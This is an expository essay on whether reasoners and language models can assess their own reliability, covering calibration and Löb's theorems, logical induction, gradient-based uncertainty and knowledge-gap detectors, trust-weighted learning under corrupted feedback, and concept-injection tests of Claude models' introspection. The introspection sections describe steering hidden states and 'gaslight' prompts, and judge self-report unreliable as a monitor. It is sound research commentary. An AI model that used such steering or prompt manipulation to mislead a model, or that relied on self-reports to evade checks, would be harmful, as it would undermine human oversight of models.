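Every probability in this proof is the forecaster's own. A forecaster in a desert who gives a 90% chance of rain every day and treats the days as independent is perfectly coherent. After rain on only 100 of 1,000 days, the forecaster still says 90% and is still certain that the long-run frequency will be 90%. Switching to 10% would be incoherent, because the forecaster's original probabilities already fixed what to say after any run of weather. Dawid called the theorem's implications for the theory of coherence destructive.

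Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no coherent forecaster is calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes. One counterexample is a place where it rains whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. At least one of these two kinds of day occurs infinitely often, and on days of that kind the forecasts miss by at least 50 percentage points on average. This doesn't contradict Dawid, because the forecaster's certainty of being calibrated doesn't cover sequences to which it gives zero probability. The forecaster gives at most a 50% chance to what actually happens each day, so it gives the first 20 days of such weather less than one chance in a million, and the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero.

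Weather doesn't respond to forecasts, but prices and elections can. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can come as close as it likes to calibration against any sequence, even one chosen by a hostile opponent, provided that the opponent can't see each day's random draw in advance. The method corrects itself by comparing past forecasts with what happened, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the forecaster's opinions about the weather. But a calibrated forecaster may still know little. If rainy and dry days alternate, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated but useless for telling which days will be rainy.

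Belot (2013) argues that failures like the one in Oakes's result are typical. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* shows that for any forecaster, the sequences on which it is calibrated form a *meagre* set, a topologist's term for a negligible one. In terms of a game, if two players take turns adding blocks of outcomes of any length to a sequence, a player who wants the forecaster to be miscalibrated can always succeed, whatever the other adds. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), which concerns similar theorems about converging on the truth, Belot concludes that Bayesian theory requires a kind of arrogance, because it requires people to be certain that they will avoid a typical failure.

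Elga (2016) replies in *Bayesian Humility* that these theorems assume *countable additivity*, the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities add up even when there are infinitely many of them. Some Bayesians reject that rule and can therefore doubt that they will converge on the truth. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018) criticize Belot's measure of what is typical in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*. By that measure, the proportion of heads in a typical sequence of coin tosses swings forever between nearly 0 and nearly 1, so anyone whose opinions fit the measure would have to hold extreme views about coins.

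That reply is a good objection to the word "typical", but Oakes's counterexample doesn't depend on that word. A forecaster's calibration depends on how well its starting probabilities fit the world, and coherence doesn't guarantee a good fit. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, proposes using reliabilism to judge which starting probabilities are reasonable, which would add a standard beyond the laws of probability.

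### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

Logicians pose the problem more precisely by asking whether a mathematical theory can prove that its own proofs are sound. One such theory is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, called *T* here. Gödel showed how to code formulas and proofs as numbers, so that some statements of arithmetic are in effect statements about what *T* can prove. The formula □*P* means "*T* proves *P*". To establish that all its own proofs are sound, *T* would have to prove □*P* → *P* for every statement *P*.

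Löb (1955) showed how little of this is possible:

If *T* proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* proves *P*.

A consistent theory *T* can therefore prove □*P* → *P*, that *P* is true if *T* proves it, only when *T* already proves *P*. Let *P* be the false statement 0 = 1. Then □*P* → *P* is equivalent to the statement that *T* never proves 0 = 1, which means that *T* is consistent. If *T* proved that, it would also prove 0 = 1. So no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

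Löb's proof needs some facts about □. If *T* proves a statement *A*, it also proves □*A*. Moreover, *T* proves that □*A* implies □□*A*, and that □*A* and □(*A* → *B*) together imply □*B*. Assume now that *T* proves □*P* → *P*. The following steps all take place within *T*:

1. Gödel's methods supply a sentence *S* that is equivalent to □*S* → *P*. Roughly, *S* means "if this sentence has a proof, then *P*".
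2. Since *S* implies □*S* → *P*, it follows that □*S* implies □(□*S* → *P*), and therefore that □*S* and □□*S* together imply □*P*.
3. But □*S* implies □□*S*, so □*S* alone implies □*P*.
4. By the assumption, □*P* implies *P*. So □*S* implies *P*.
5. Step 4 is exactly what *S* expresses, so *T* has now proved *S*, and therefore also □*S*.
6. By step 4 again, *P* follows.

The theorem still allows Peano arithmetic to prove the consistency of every finite selection of its own axioms, although it can't combine these proofs into one proof that all its axioms are consistent together. A stronger theory can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but it can't prove its own consistency, which leads to a regress much like that of outside checks. Even a theory's proof of its own consistency would be little evidence that it is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including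 that one. The proof would be another check that an unreliable system could pass.

### Self-trust by degrees

Löb's theorem applies to proof, which is all or nothing. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies what a reasoner can believe about itself if it holds mathematical statements with varying degrees of confidence. The reasoner assigns probabilities to statements and revises them each day, while a separate *deductive process* supplies proven theorems. The probabilities act as prices in a betting market, and the reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. The paper gives an algorithm that meets this condition, though it is far too slow for practical use.

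Logical inductors learn to estimate their own current probabilities accurately. If today's probability of a statement φ lies clearly between two values *a* and *b*, the inductor gives a probability close to 1 to the claim that it does. If it lies clearly outside that range, the inductor gives the claim a probability close to 0. Otherwise a trader could compute today's probabilities and profit by betting on claims about them. The inductor can remain uncertain when the probability is very close to *a* or *b*. This happens with the sentence "today's probability of this sentence is below 50%". A probability clearly below 50% would make the sentence true and one clearly above would make it false, so the inductor's probability approaches 50%, where it can no longer determine whether that probability is above or below 50%.

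The self-trust theorem concerns the inductor's later opinions. Write **P**ₙ for the probabilities on day *n* and **P**ₘ for those on some later day *m*. The theorem says roughly that

**P**ₙ(φ | **P**ₘ(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*

where ≳ means that any shortfall vanishes as *n* grows. If the inductor supposes that it will later give a conjecture more than 90%, it should already give the conjecture at least about 90% on that supposition.

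The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "greater than *p*" with a weight *w*. The weight is 0 when the later probability is *p* or less, rises steadily to 1 over a narrow band above *p*, and stays there. With **E**ₙ for the expected value on day *n*, and 1(φ) equal to 1 if φ is true and 0 otherwise, the theorem states that

**E**ₙ[1(φ) · *w*] ≳ *p* · **E**ₙ[*w*]

The theorem uses a blurred threshold to handle self-referring sentences. Suppose φ says that its own probability on day *m* will be below 50%. If that probability turns out to be above 50%, φ is certainly false, so a rule with a sharp threshold would fail. With the blurred threshold, both sides of the formula are close to zero and the theorem holds.

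This trust is weaker than the kind Löb's theorem rules out, because the inductor treats its later beliefs as well informed without having to accept that they are all true. The guarantee also holds only in the long run, over sequences of statements that a computer can list efficiently. It doesn't specify a day by which the inductor's trust in itself will be accurate for a particular statement.

For any computable bound on proof length, however fast it grows from day to day, an inductor based on Peano arithmetic becomes nearly certain that no proof within the day's bound leads to a contradiction. But its probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent, with no bound on proof length, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because an inductor becomes certain only of what its theory proves.

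Garrabrant and colleagues also obtain a kind of calibration that Dawid's theorem doesn't provide. If the theory can settle every statement to which the inductor gives about 80%, and the proportion it proves converges, that proportion converges to about 80%. The inductor can be calibrated to what the theory actually proves because the deductive process supplies those results from outside the market. But this doesn't protect the inductor if the axioms are wrong. Adding the false statement "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic gives a consistent theory, and an inductor based on it would satisfy the self-trust theorem while growing certain of a falsehood.

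### Evidence short of a certificate

These results prevent a reasoner from certifying its methods as a whole when every step of the certificate uses those methods, but they still allow it to learn something about its own reliability. How much it can learn depends on whether the test would have revealed a fault.

Roxanne can find some faults without a dipstick. If her gauge reads a quarter full in the morning and full in the evening, and she didn't stop for petrol, something is wrong with it. Suppose an erratic gauge would show an impossible rise like this on 30% of trips. Its chance of showing none in ten trips is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so ten trips without one are good evidence that the gauge isn't erratic. But they don't show whether it always reads a little too high. The reading on a gauge with that fault would fall as smoothly as on an accurate one, and she could run out of petrol with the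 needle still above empty.

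## Whether gradients show what a model does not know

The gradient of a model that has thoroughly learned a falsehood can be as uninformative as a fuel gauge that always reads too high, and a one-layer logistic model is enough to show why. The model multiplies an input **x** by a list of weights **w** and turns the result into the probability of answering "yes":

*p* = σ(**w** · **x**)

Suppose the input encodes the question "Is the Great Wall of China visible from the Moon?" and has length 1, and the model gives the wrong answer, "yes", a probability of 0.99. Let *y* be 1 if the label is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". With the loss that trained Gnosis, the gradient with respect to the weights is

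(*p* − *y*) **x**

and its squared length is (*p* − *y*)². If someone supplies the true label, "no", this is 0.99², or 0.98. If the model's own answer serves as the label, it is 0.01², or 0.0001. The model and its error are the same in both cases, and only the label has changed. But anyone who has the true label can see the error without computing a gradient.

Training doesn't solve this. Suppose the correct answer to a question is "no", but 99 of its 100 appearances in the training data are labelled "yes". The average gradient is then (*p* − 0.99) **x**, which vanishes when the model gives "yes" a probability *p* of 0.99, just as it would if "yes" were true. A vanishing average gradient therefore shows that the model fits its training labels, including any errors in them. The one correctly labelled example has a squared gradient of 0.98, so it looks like the outlier.

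A large gradient isn't a reliable sign of ignorance. A model that gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads has nothing left to learn about it, yet every toss still produces a squared gradient of 0.25.

### A gradient that needs no label

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, avoid the label by taking the gradient of the model's prediction instead of its loss. Their starting point is that training produces one setting of the parameters, θ*, although many other settings would fit the training data about as well. If those settings disagree about an answer, the data haven't settled it. The variance of the prediction across the settings is therefore a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Computing it exactly is not feasible for a large language model, so they approximate it:

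1. Let *p*(θ) be the probability that the model gives an answer when its parameters are θ. Near θ*, replace this function with a straight line, *p*(θ) ≈ *p*(θ*) + **g** · (θ − θ*), where **g** is the gradient of the probability at θ*.
2. Only the last term varies, so Var[*p*(θ)] ≈ **g**ᵀ Σ **g**. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each parameter varies across the plausible settings, and which parameters vary together.
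3. Assume that all parameters vary independently and by the same amount, so that Σ = σ²*I*. The variance becomes σ²‖**g**‖².
4. Drop σ², which is the same for every question and so can't affect how one model's answers rank.

The estimate of epistemic uncertainty is then the squared gradient norm, ‖**g**‖², and the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which needs no gradient. For an answer of several tokens, Grünefeld and colleagues average the token probabilities before taking the gradient, so one backward pass is enough. The method took 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per answer, and methods that sample additional answers took 46 to 107 times as long.

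In the logistic model, **g** is *p*(1 − *p*) **x**. For an input of length 1, the estimate is about 0.0001 when *p* is 0.99 and 0.0625 when *p* is 0.5. The false belief about the Great Wall therefore still looks safe. If nearly all the training text repeats the myth, this result is correct by Bayesian standards, because the parameter settings that fit the text all give the same answer. Epistemic uncertainty in this sense is low whenever the data firmly determine an answer, even if the data are wrong.

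The straight-line estimate can also miss real disagreement between settings. The model gives a probability of 0.99 when its weight along **x** is about 4.6. Suppose the standard deviation of that weight across the plausible settings is also 4.6. About 16% of the settings then have a negative weight and give "no" the higher probability, and the variance of *p* is about 0.09. The first-order estimate is only 0.002, even with the correct variance for the weight, because the curve is almost flat where the line touches it.

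### What a uniform covariance leaves out

Assuming equal variance also discards information about how much relevant data the model was trained on, which a Bayesian model keeps in its covariance. Suppose two questions have inputs of length 1 that are at right angles, and the logistic model was trained on the first question 1,000 times, with the labels evenly split, and never on the second. It gives "yes" a probability of 50% for both questions, so both have a squared gradient norm of 0.0625.

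If the weights start with a variance of 1 and the estimate uses the covariance implied by the data, each example of the first question adds *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.25 to the precision (one divided by the variance) of its weight. After 1,000 examples the precision is 251, and the estimate falls to 0.0625 / 251, or 0.00025. For the second question, the estimate stays at 0.0625. The first question is like a fair coin, and the second is unfamiliar. The method is meant to distinguish these two cases, which the gradient norm can't do in this small model.

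Grünefeld and colleagues defend the uniform covariance partly on practical grounds. Developers rarely release their training data, so anyone estimating the covariance has to use substitute text, and the wrong substitute can give misleading results. They trained a small language model to sort messages from 20 newsgroups, then estimated the covariance of its last layer from messages on one group of topics at a time. Each substitute made the model look too certain about the topics in that substitute. The uncertainty ranking under a uniform covariance had a correlation of 0.979 with the ranking based on all the topics, compared with 0.920 to 0.962 for the substitutes. A representative sample did slightly better, at 0.984, but someone without the training data can't know which sample is representative.

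They also argue that the covariance of large models is close to uniform anyway. Training data seem to constrain such a model's parameters in relatively few directions, and in the others the parameters vary as the prior allows, which is equally in all directions. They cite studies in which covariance estimates for large language models were nearly uniform, but only because a constant that engineers add for numerical stability outweighed the other terms. This result is better evidence about the estimates than about the models. The gradient for a familiar question might also lie mostly along the few directions that the data did constrain. However, training tends to shrink the gradients of well-learned examples, so the norm may carry some information about familiarity even without the covariance.

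The approximation was tested against a reference method that samples many parameter settings in proportion to how plausible the data make them, which is practical only for small models. Across six classification problems, the rank correlation between the squared gradient norm and the reference ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. It was lowest for a network that separated two concentric rings of points. Replacing the uniform covariance with an estimated one raised that correlation only to 0.46, so the uniform covariance wasn't the main problem there. It was the main problem in a curve-fitting task with 97 parameters, where the estimated covariance raised the correlation from 0.81 to 0.97.

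The method may work better on larger models. In a series of models trained on a rings problem, the correlation fell from 0.97 with 12 parameters to 0.66 with about 17,000, then recovered to 0.87 with about a million. A reference method that needs less compute allowed comparisons up to 67 million parameters, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. This is an easier test, because that reference ignores correlations between parameters, as the uniform covariance does. Nobody can run the full reference on the language models in the next experiment, which had at least a billion parameters.

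### Predicting wrong answers

Agreement with the reference shows that the gradient norm can track how far the data settle an answer. Users care more about whether the answer is right. Grünefeld and colleagues tested this with four language models on TriviaQA, which asks for facts, and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Another language model marked the answers by comparing them with reference answers. For each signal, a classifier then learned from these marks to predict correctness. The average AUROC figures were:

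| Signal | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (epistemic) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| *p*(1 − *p*) (aleatoric) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Self-assessment, P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |

On TriviaQA, the gradient norm alone was little better than guessing, and the model's judgement of its own answer was clearly the best signal. The combined estimate did best on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, but most of its score came from the output probabilities. Adding the gradient norm to them raised the AUROC there by 0.027 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.054). On TriviaQA the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Grünefeld and colleagues accept that results vary too much between models for anyone to rely on the method for individual answers.

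They attribute the difference between the tests to the kind of error each provokes. A model can memorize a distorted fact as firmly as a correct one, and the gradient then doesn't reveal the error, as in the Great Wall example. With a common misconception, the training text may contain both the myth and its correction, so the plausible parameter settings may disagree. This explanation makes sense, but the evidence is weak. For two of the four models, the gradient norm did better on TriviaQA than on TruthfulQA. The average is higher on TruthfulQA mainly because of Phi-4, which scored 0.63 there and 0.42 on TriviaQA.

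The signal also failed to transfer between models. When the classifier was trained on three models' answers and used to predict whether the fourth's were correct, the average AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.49, depending on the version and the test. Phi-4's gradient norm scored 0.63 on TruthfulQA with a classifier trained on its own answers, but 0.37 with one trained on the other models' answers. The two scores add up to 1 because a classifier of this kind with a single input can only keep the order of the answers or reverse it, and the one trained on the other models learned the wrong direction.

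Differences in scale could have caused the reversal. Multiplying the logistic model's inputs by 10 and dividing its weights by 10 leaves every prediction the same but makes the squared gradient norm 100 times larger. If one model in a pool has both larger gradients and more correct answers, a classifier trained on the pool may learn to associate large gradients with correct answers. Dividing by the overall size of the parameters didn't fix the problem. A developer therefore needs labelled answers from the model in use to find out whether its large gradients go with correct or incorrect answers.

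### Uncertainty outside the weights

A method based on parameters can also misclassify uncertainty that has nothing to do with them. If a model asked for the capital of Georgia gives Tbilisi and Atlanta 50% each, the formula *p*(1 − *p*) counts this uncertainty as aleatoric, yet the user could remove it by saying which Georgia they meant. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, propose calling uncertainty epistemic whenever some available experiment could reduce it. Asking the user a question counts as an experiment, and so does retrieving a document. For a question *x* and extra context *C*, the reducible part is

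*H*(*Y* | *x*) − E[*H*(*Y* | *x*, *C*)]

which is the entropy of the answer now minus its average entropy once the context is known. For Georgia, this is one bit minus zero. The same uncertainty would be aleatoric for a system that had no way to ask.

This definition is more useful for a developer because it shows what to do about the uncertainty. But the formula uses the model's own probabilities, so errors in them affect the result. When the model puts 99% on the wrong answer about the Great Wall, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, and no experiment can have a larger expected benefit. Looking up the answer would correct the model, but by this measure it would have little value.

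### The shape of a gradient

A gradient's shape might be informative even when its size is not. In *GRADE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) use the shape to predict whether a model can answer a question. They were dissatisfied with probes that read hidden states directly, because when they added a retrieved document to a set of questions, the hidden states separated clearly by whether there was a document but not by whether the answer was correct.

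GRADE works on the feed-forward block in each layer, where earlier research suggests that models store much of their factual knowledge:

1. Run the question through the model and record the block's hidden states **h**, one for each token.
2. Choose a loss, run a backward pass, and record the gradient **g** for the weight matrix that multiplies **h**. Each row of **g** is a weighted sum of the hidden states, so **g** can only point in directions that **h** already contains.
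3. Measure how many directions each one effectively uses. This is the *stable rank*, which adds up the strengths of all the directions and divides by the strongest. Strengths of 10, 1 and 1 give 1.2, while 10, 9 and 8 give 2.7.
4. Divide the stable rank of **g** by that of **h** to get one ratio per layer.
5. Feed the ratios from all layers to a small network, which outputs the probability that the model can answer the question.

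GRADE computes the loss in step 2 without the true answer. One version, applied before the model answers, uses the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities as the loss. The other, applied afterwards, uses the model's own answer as the label and squares the strengths in step 3. In the logistic model, using the model's own answer as the label made the squared gradient 0.0001. The size of the entropy gradient is no better a guide to the model's uncertainty, since it is zero at *p* = 0.5, where the model is least certain, and also approaches zero as the model becomes certain.

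The stable rank avoids this problem because it ignores size. Dividing all the strengths by a thousand changes neither 1.2 nor 2.7, so even a tiny gradient has a shape that a detector can use. Wang and colleagues interpret the ratio as the share of the activated knowledge that the model would need to update to answer the question. That interpretation is doubtful when the target is the model's own wrong answer, because the update would make that answer more probable.

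Their results give another reason to doubt this reading. The ratios for answerable and unanswerable questions were hard to tell apart in any one layer, and only the pattern across layers differed. Setting a threshold on one layer's ratio, or on the average, worked clearly worse than the trained network. The ratio doesn't seem to measure a knowledge gap by itself, but is part of a pattern that the network learned from labelled examples.

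To make those labels, Wang and colleagues sampled five or ten answers to each question. On most tests, a question counted as answerable if at least 80% of the answers were right, and as unanswerable if at most 20% were. The AUROC figures for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters were:

| Test | Output entropy | Hidden-state probe (Align-P) | GRADE before answering | GRADE after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
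| Natural Questions (search queries) | 0.643 | 0.793 | 0.888 | 0.841 |
| TriviaQA | 0.691 | 0.855 | 0.895 | 0.774 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several articles) | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.810 | 0.857 |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 0.728 | 0.506 | 0.751 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.496 | 0.766 | 0.767 | 0.893 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 0.704 | 0.607 | 0.841 | 0.962 |

These results are much better than those for the gradient norm. The better of the two GRADE versions also had a higher AUROC than the main comparison methods on every test with Qwen and Gemma models. The version that uses the entropy before answering mostly worked better for simple facts, while the version that uses the answer mostly worked better when the model had to combine facts or reason in steps.

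The figures probably overstate GRADE's advantage somewhat. Wang and colleagues dropped the questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time, which made up between 8% and 23% of each set and are likely to be the hardest to classify. The comparison probe also had an odd result on MMLU. It classified 75.9% of questions correctly, more than either version of GRADE, but its AUROC was close to chance, which can happen when one label is much more common than the other. Probes on hidden states in other research have reached an AUROC of about 0.88 on trivia, so the advantage of gradients there may be small.

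The evidence that GRADE is robust is stronger. When the probes were trained on HotpotQA questions without documents and tested on questions with documents, GRADE's AUROC was 0.842 and Align-P's was 0.673. Comparing gradients with hidden states also made the measure less sensitive to input length, which had a correlation of 0.59 with the rank of the hidden states but 0.18 with the ratio.

The test that bears most directly on the Great Wall example used 500 questions to which a model kept giving the same wrong answer. Checking for agreement between samples could not catch any of these errors, because the samples always agreed. Output entropy caught 32.8%, Align-P 67.5% and GRADE 72.6%. So the internal states may contain some trace of an error that the model repeats every time. But all 500 answers were wrong, so a detector that flagged every question would have scored 100%. The 72.6% is hard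 to interpret without the rate of false alarms on questions the model consistently gets right.

### Watching gradients over time

The way a learner's gradients change over thousands of steps might reveal a fault that no single gradient does. Zhang and colleagues base their Monitor-Trust-Regulator scheme on this idea. They consider a learner that acts, receives feedback and updates its parameters. Each piece of feedback is either faithful or misleading, but the learner isn't told which, and individual pieces of the two kinds can look identical. The learner's beliefs also affect what it does next, and so what feedback it gets.

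Their proposition is that momentary signals can leave such a learner settled on false beliefs, even while it appears to perform well. They support it with an intuition instead of a proof, but a simple case with two levers and two possible worlds shows that it is right. In the first world, the left lever always wins and the reports are accurate, while in the second, the right lever always wins and every report is reversed. In both, the learner is told that the left lever wins and the right one loses, so it becomes equally sure of the left lever, with equally small gradients, even though that belief is false in the second world.

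The proposed remedy has three parts:

- The *monitor* tracks how the learner changes over a recent window, using the drift in its choices, how consistently it prefers the same action, and how much its uncertainty fluctuates.
- The *trust estimator* sorts experiences into two clusters by these measurements. The trust *w* in an experience is the probability that it belongs to the stable cluster.
- The *regulator* multiplies each update by that trust:

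θ ← θ − η *w* ∇*L*

Here η is the usual step size and ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss. An experience with a trust of 0.2 moves the parameters a fifth as far as it otherwise would. Trust changes more slowly than the parameters, so it does not react to every fluctuation. It can recover if the evidence improves.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated running robot. They replaced 30% of its rewards with random values and trained it five times with each method:

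| Method | Average return | Spread between runs | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 804.6 | 136.6 | 383.1 |
| With trust weighting | 854.4 | 103.3 | 633.5 |

The average gain of about 50 points is less than half the spread between runs, so it could easily be due to chance. The worst case improved much more, but that result is based on only five runs.

This corruption also falls outside the proposition, because it makes the feedback noisy without making it misleading. If the true reward is *r* and the random values average *m*, the robot receives 0.7*r* + 0.3*m* on average. The second term is the same for every action, so the action with the best true reward still looks best. A further test replaced rewards only in certain states, which can make those states look better or worse than they are. In that test, the average return was 1,914 with trust weighting and 1,054 without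 it, the strongest result in the paper.

In another run, every reward was reversed for the first 30% of training. Trust was low until the true rewards returned, then recovered. The learner seems to have detected that the feedback was consistently false, but some of the early distrust may just reflect that it hadn't settled yet, since trust also took time to build when the feedback was noisy and unbiased.

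In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues observed a classifier without intervening. For the first 6,000 of 20,000 steps, every 3 was labeled as an 8 and every 5 as a 6. After that, the labels were correct. Accuracy recovered to about 98%, but the entropy of the predictions fell during the misleading phase and stayed low. Zhang and colleagues call this "epistemic lock-in" and conclude that performance can recover while the internal beliefs remain distorted. They also report that entropy distinguished the misleading phase from the later one with an AUROC of 0.81.

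The conclusion doesn't follow from this evidence. A sound classifier with 98% accuracy should have low entropy. Entropy also usually falls as a classifier learns, so it would probably separate early steps from late ones even if every label were correct. A comparison run with correct labels throughout would settle this, but Zhang and colleagues don't describe one.

They don't claim that their version of the scheme is the best one. Nor do they claim that it would withstand an opponent who adapts to it, because the learner's internal changes might then carry no usable information. They state that the scheme assumes misleading feedback leaves slow traces in how the learner changes, and they leave its use on large language models for later work.

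The argument depends mostly on that assumption, and accumulating evidence slowly can't replace it. The monitor's measurements and the trust estimate depend on the feedback the learner has received. In the two worlds with the levers, that feedback is identical, so the trust is identical too, however long the window. According to the proposition itself, the false beliefs in such cases are unrecoverable without reliability labels from outside. Slow internal evidence can therefore help only when honest and misleading feedback affect the learner differently.

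In those cases, the scheme treats stability as a sign of honesty. Suppose 70% of the feedback about the levers is honest and the rest is reversed, and the monitor gives the majority a trust of 0.9 and the conflicting minority 0.1. Honest feedback then makes up about 95% of the total weight. But if only 30% is honest, the same procedure cuts the honest share to under 5%, and the learner becomes more confident in the wrong lever than it would have been without the monitor. The monitor can't distinguish these two situations, but a person can start to by pulling a lever and seeing whether it pays out.

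## Whether a model can detect a change in its internal state

Researchers can test whether a language model notices a change in its internal state by making the change and then asking the model about it. They know which hidden states they altered and by how much, so they can check the model's report, which is rarely possible with claims about inner states. Lindsey ran this kind of test on nine of Anthropic's Claude models, the newest being Opus 4.1 (2025).

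A model can be right about itself for reasons that have nothing to do with its current state. Lindsey therefore sets four criteria for *introspective awareness*:

- *Accuracy*: the model's description of its state is true.
- *Grounding*: the description depends causally on the state.
- *Internality*: the state influences the description inside the model, and not through text the model has already written. A model that infers from its own odd replies that somebody has manipulated it fails here, because any reader of the conversation could infer the same.
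- *Metacognitive representation*: the model represents something about the state itself, and doesn't just turn the state into words.

The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about" and continues with the most likely word, "love". The answer is accurate, but the model could give it without having registered the thought before producing the word. Lindsey instead asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. A tendency to say "love" doesn't by itself change a "no" to a "yes", so a correct "yes" suggests that the model represented something about its state, even if only that the state was unusual. Lindsey considers this indirect evidence.

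### Injecting a thought

The procedure, called *concept injection*, has five steps:

1. Choose a word, such as "bread". Give the model the request "Tell me about bread" and record the hidden state at one layer just before the reply.
2. Subtract the average state recorded for other words. The remaining vector **v** stands for what is particular to bread.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials.
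4. From just before the question until the end of the reply, add the vector to the hidden state **h** at the same layer, with a strength α: **h** ← **h** + α**v**. In control trials, add nothing.
5. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

Lindsey used 50 random words, and another Claude model judged the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, report an injection and name the concept. It also had to report the injection before mentioning the word, because otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from reading the word in its own reply.

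Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting, a strength of 2 at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the standard Claude models gave a false positive in 100 control trials. Injection also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions that it normally answers "no".

Detection depended heavily on the strength and layer of the injection. The model usually didn't report weak injections, while strong ones took over its reply. When injected with "dust", for example, it claimed to see a speck of it. When the injection was in a late layer, the model sometimes reported the thought only after writing the word. In one failed trial, where the injected word was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

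This is too unreliable for a monitor. The absence of false alarms in 100 trials doesn't rule out a true false-alarm rate of 3%, which would produce that result about 5% of the time. At that rate, if someone tampered with one conversation in 100 and the model detected 20% of those cases, only about 6% of its alarms would be genuine.

Lindsey had also told the model what to look for, whereas a collapsing model gets no advance description of the fault. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 said "yes" more often with an injection (42%) than without (20%), but only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

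### Disowning a planted word

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model read a sentence and had to give the first word that came to mind. The researcher then filled in the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually answered that it was an accident.

A model could reach that verdict by rereading the conversation and judging "bread" an unlikely reply. It could also compare "bread" with what its earlier hidden states had prepared it to say. To separate the two explanations, Lindsey injected "bread" into the hidden states the model computed while reading the sentence, before the planted reply. The text stayed the same, so rereading should have led to the same verdict. But Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often, and sometimes invented a reason for having chosen it. Injecting a different word didn't have this effect,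 and neither did injecting "bread" after the reply.

The verdict therefore depended partly on the earlier hidden states. Injections just over halfway through the model had the strongest effect, while those at the layer that worked best in the first experiment had none. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms.

This result is discouraging for detecting collapse. The check can catch a word that differs from what the model was about to say, but it accepted the word when Lindsey also changed what the model was about to say. Teaching a model a falsehood in training probably has the same effect, because the model is then about to say the falsehood. An invented ruling such as *Varghese* would probably pass too, because nobody planted it in the reply.

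### An injection, or just something odd?

In Lindsey's first experiment, every trial was either normal or injected, so "someone has altered my hidden states" and "something here is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. A correct answer therefore can't show which of them the model detected. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) separated the two by adding a third kind of trial, which they call "gaslight". The prompt opens with lines telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept and must mention it in every response, but the experimenters don't alter the hidden states.

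The models first had to choose between two answers, injection or no injection. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms in normal trials and a fair number of detections in injected ones. But both labelled many gaslight trials as injections. Gemma-3-27B never raised a false alarm in a normal trial, but it reported an injection in 48.5% of gaslight trials and only 10.9% of real injections. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection.

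The model may also make these false reports because they are an easy way to obey the gaslight prompt. That prompt orders it to bring up the concept, and the question asks it to name a concept only if it reports an injection. Lindsey had tested for a similar problem by inviting Opus 4.1 to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and the model still detected 18% of injections.

When Singh and colleagues added "prompt manipulation" as a third answer, the models could name the concept without claiming an injection. Llama-3.1-70B still performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen-3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. With a second wording of the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows:

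| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Used the gaslight prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model reported a change in 78% of injected trials, but it attributed the change to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. When it reported interference, it chose "injection" 52% of the time in injected trials and 38% in gaslight trials, a weak tendency in the right direction. The results varied widely between concepts.

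The choice of layer may have made the task harder. Singh and colleagues used the setting at which each model detected injections best, which for Llama-3.1-70B was layer 2 of 80. A change this close to the input may resemble a change in the text more than a later change would. Lindsey's injections worked best two-thirds of the way through the model.

Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to irregularity can explain the models' reports. They don't conclude that the models lack introspection, because the three-way test can't settle that. A model might represent its own state correctly without knowing where the state came from, much as people remember a fact but forget who told them. It could also pass the test without representing its state at all. Suppose an injection makes the hidden-state vector longer, and any long vector raises the probability of the sentence "my activations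 were altered". The sentence would then be a reliable report, but the model would have produced it without introspection.

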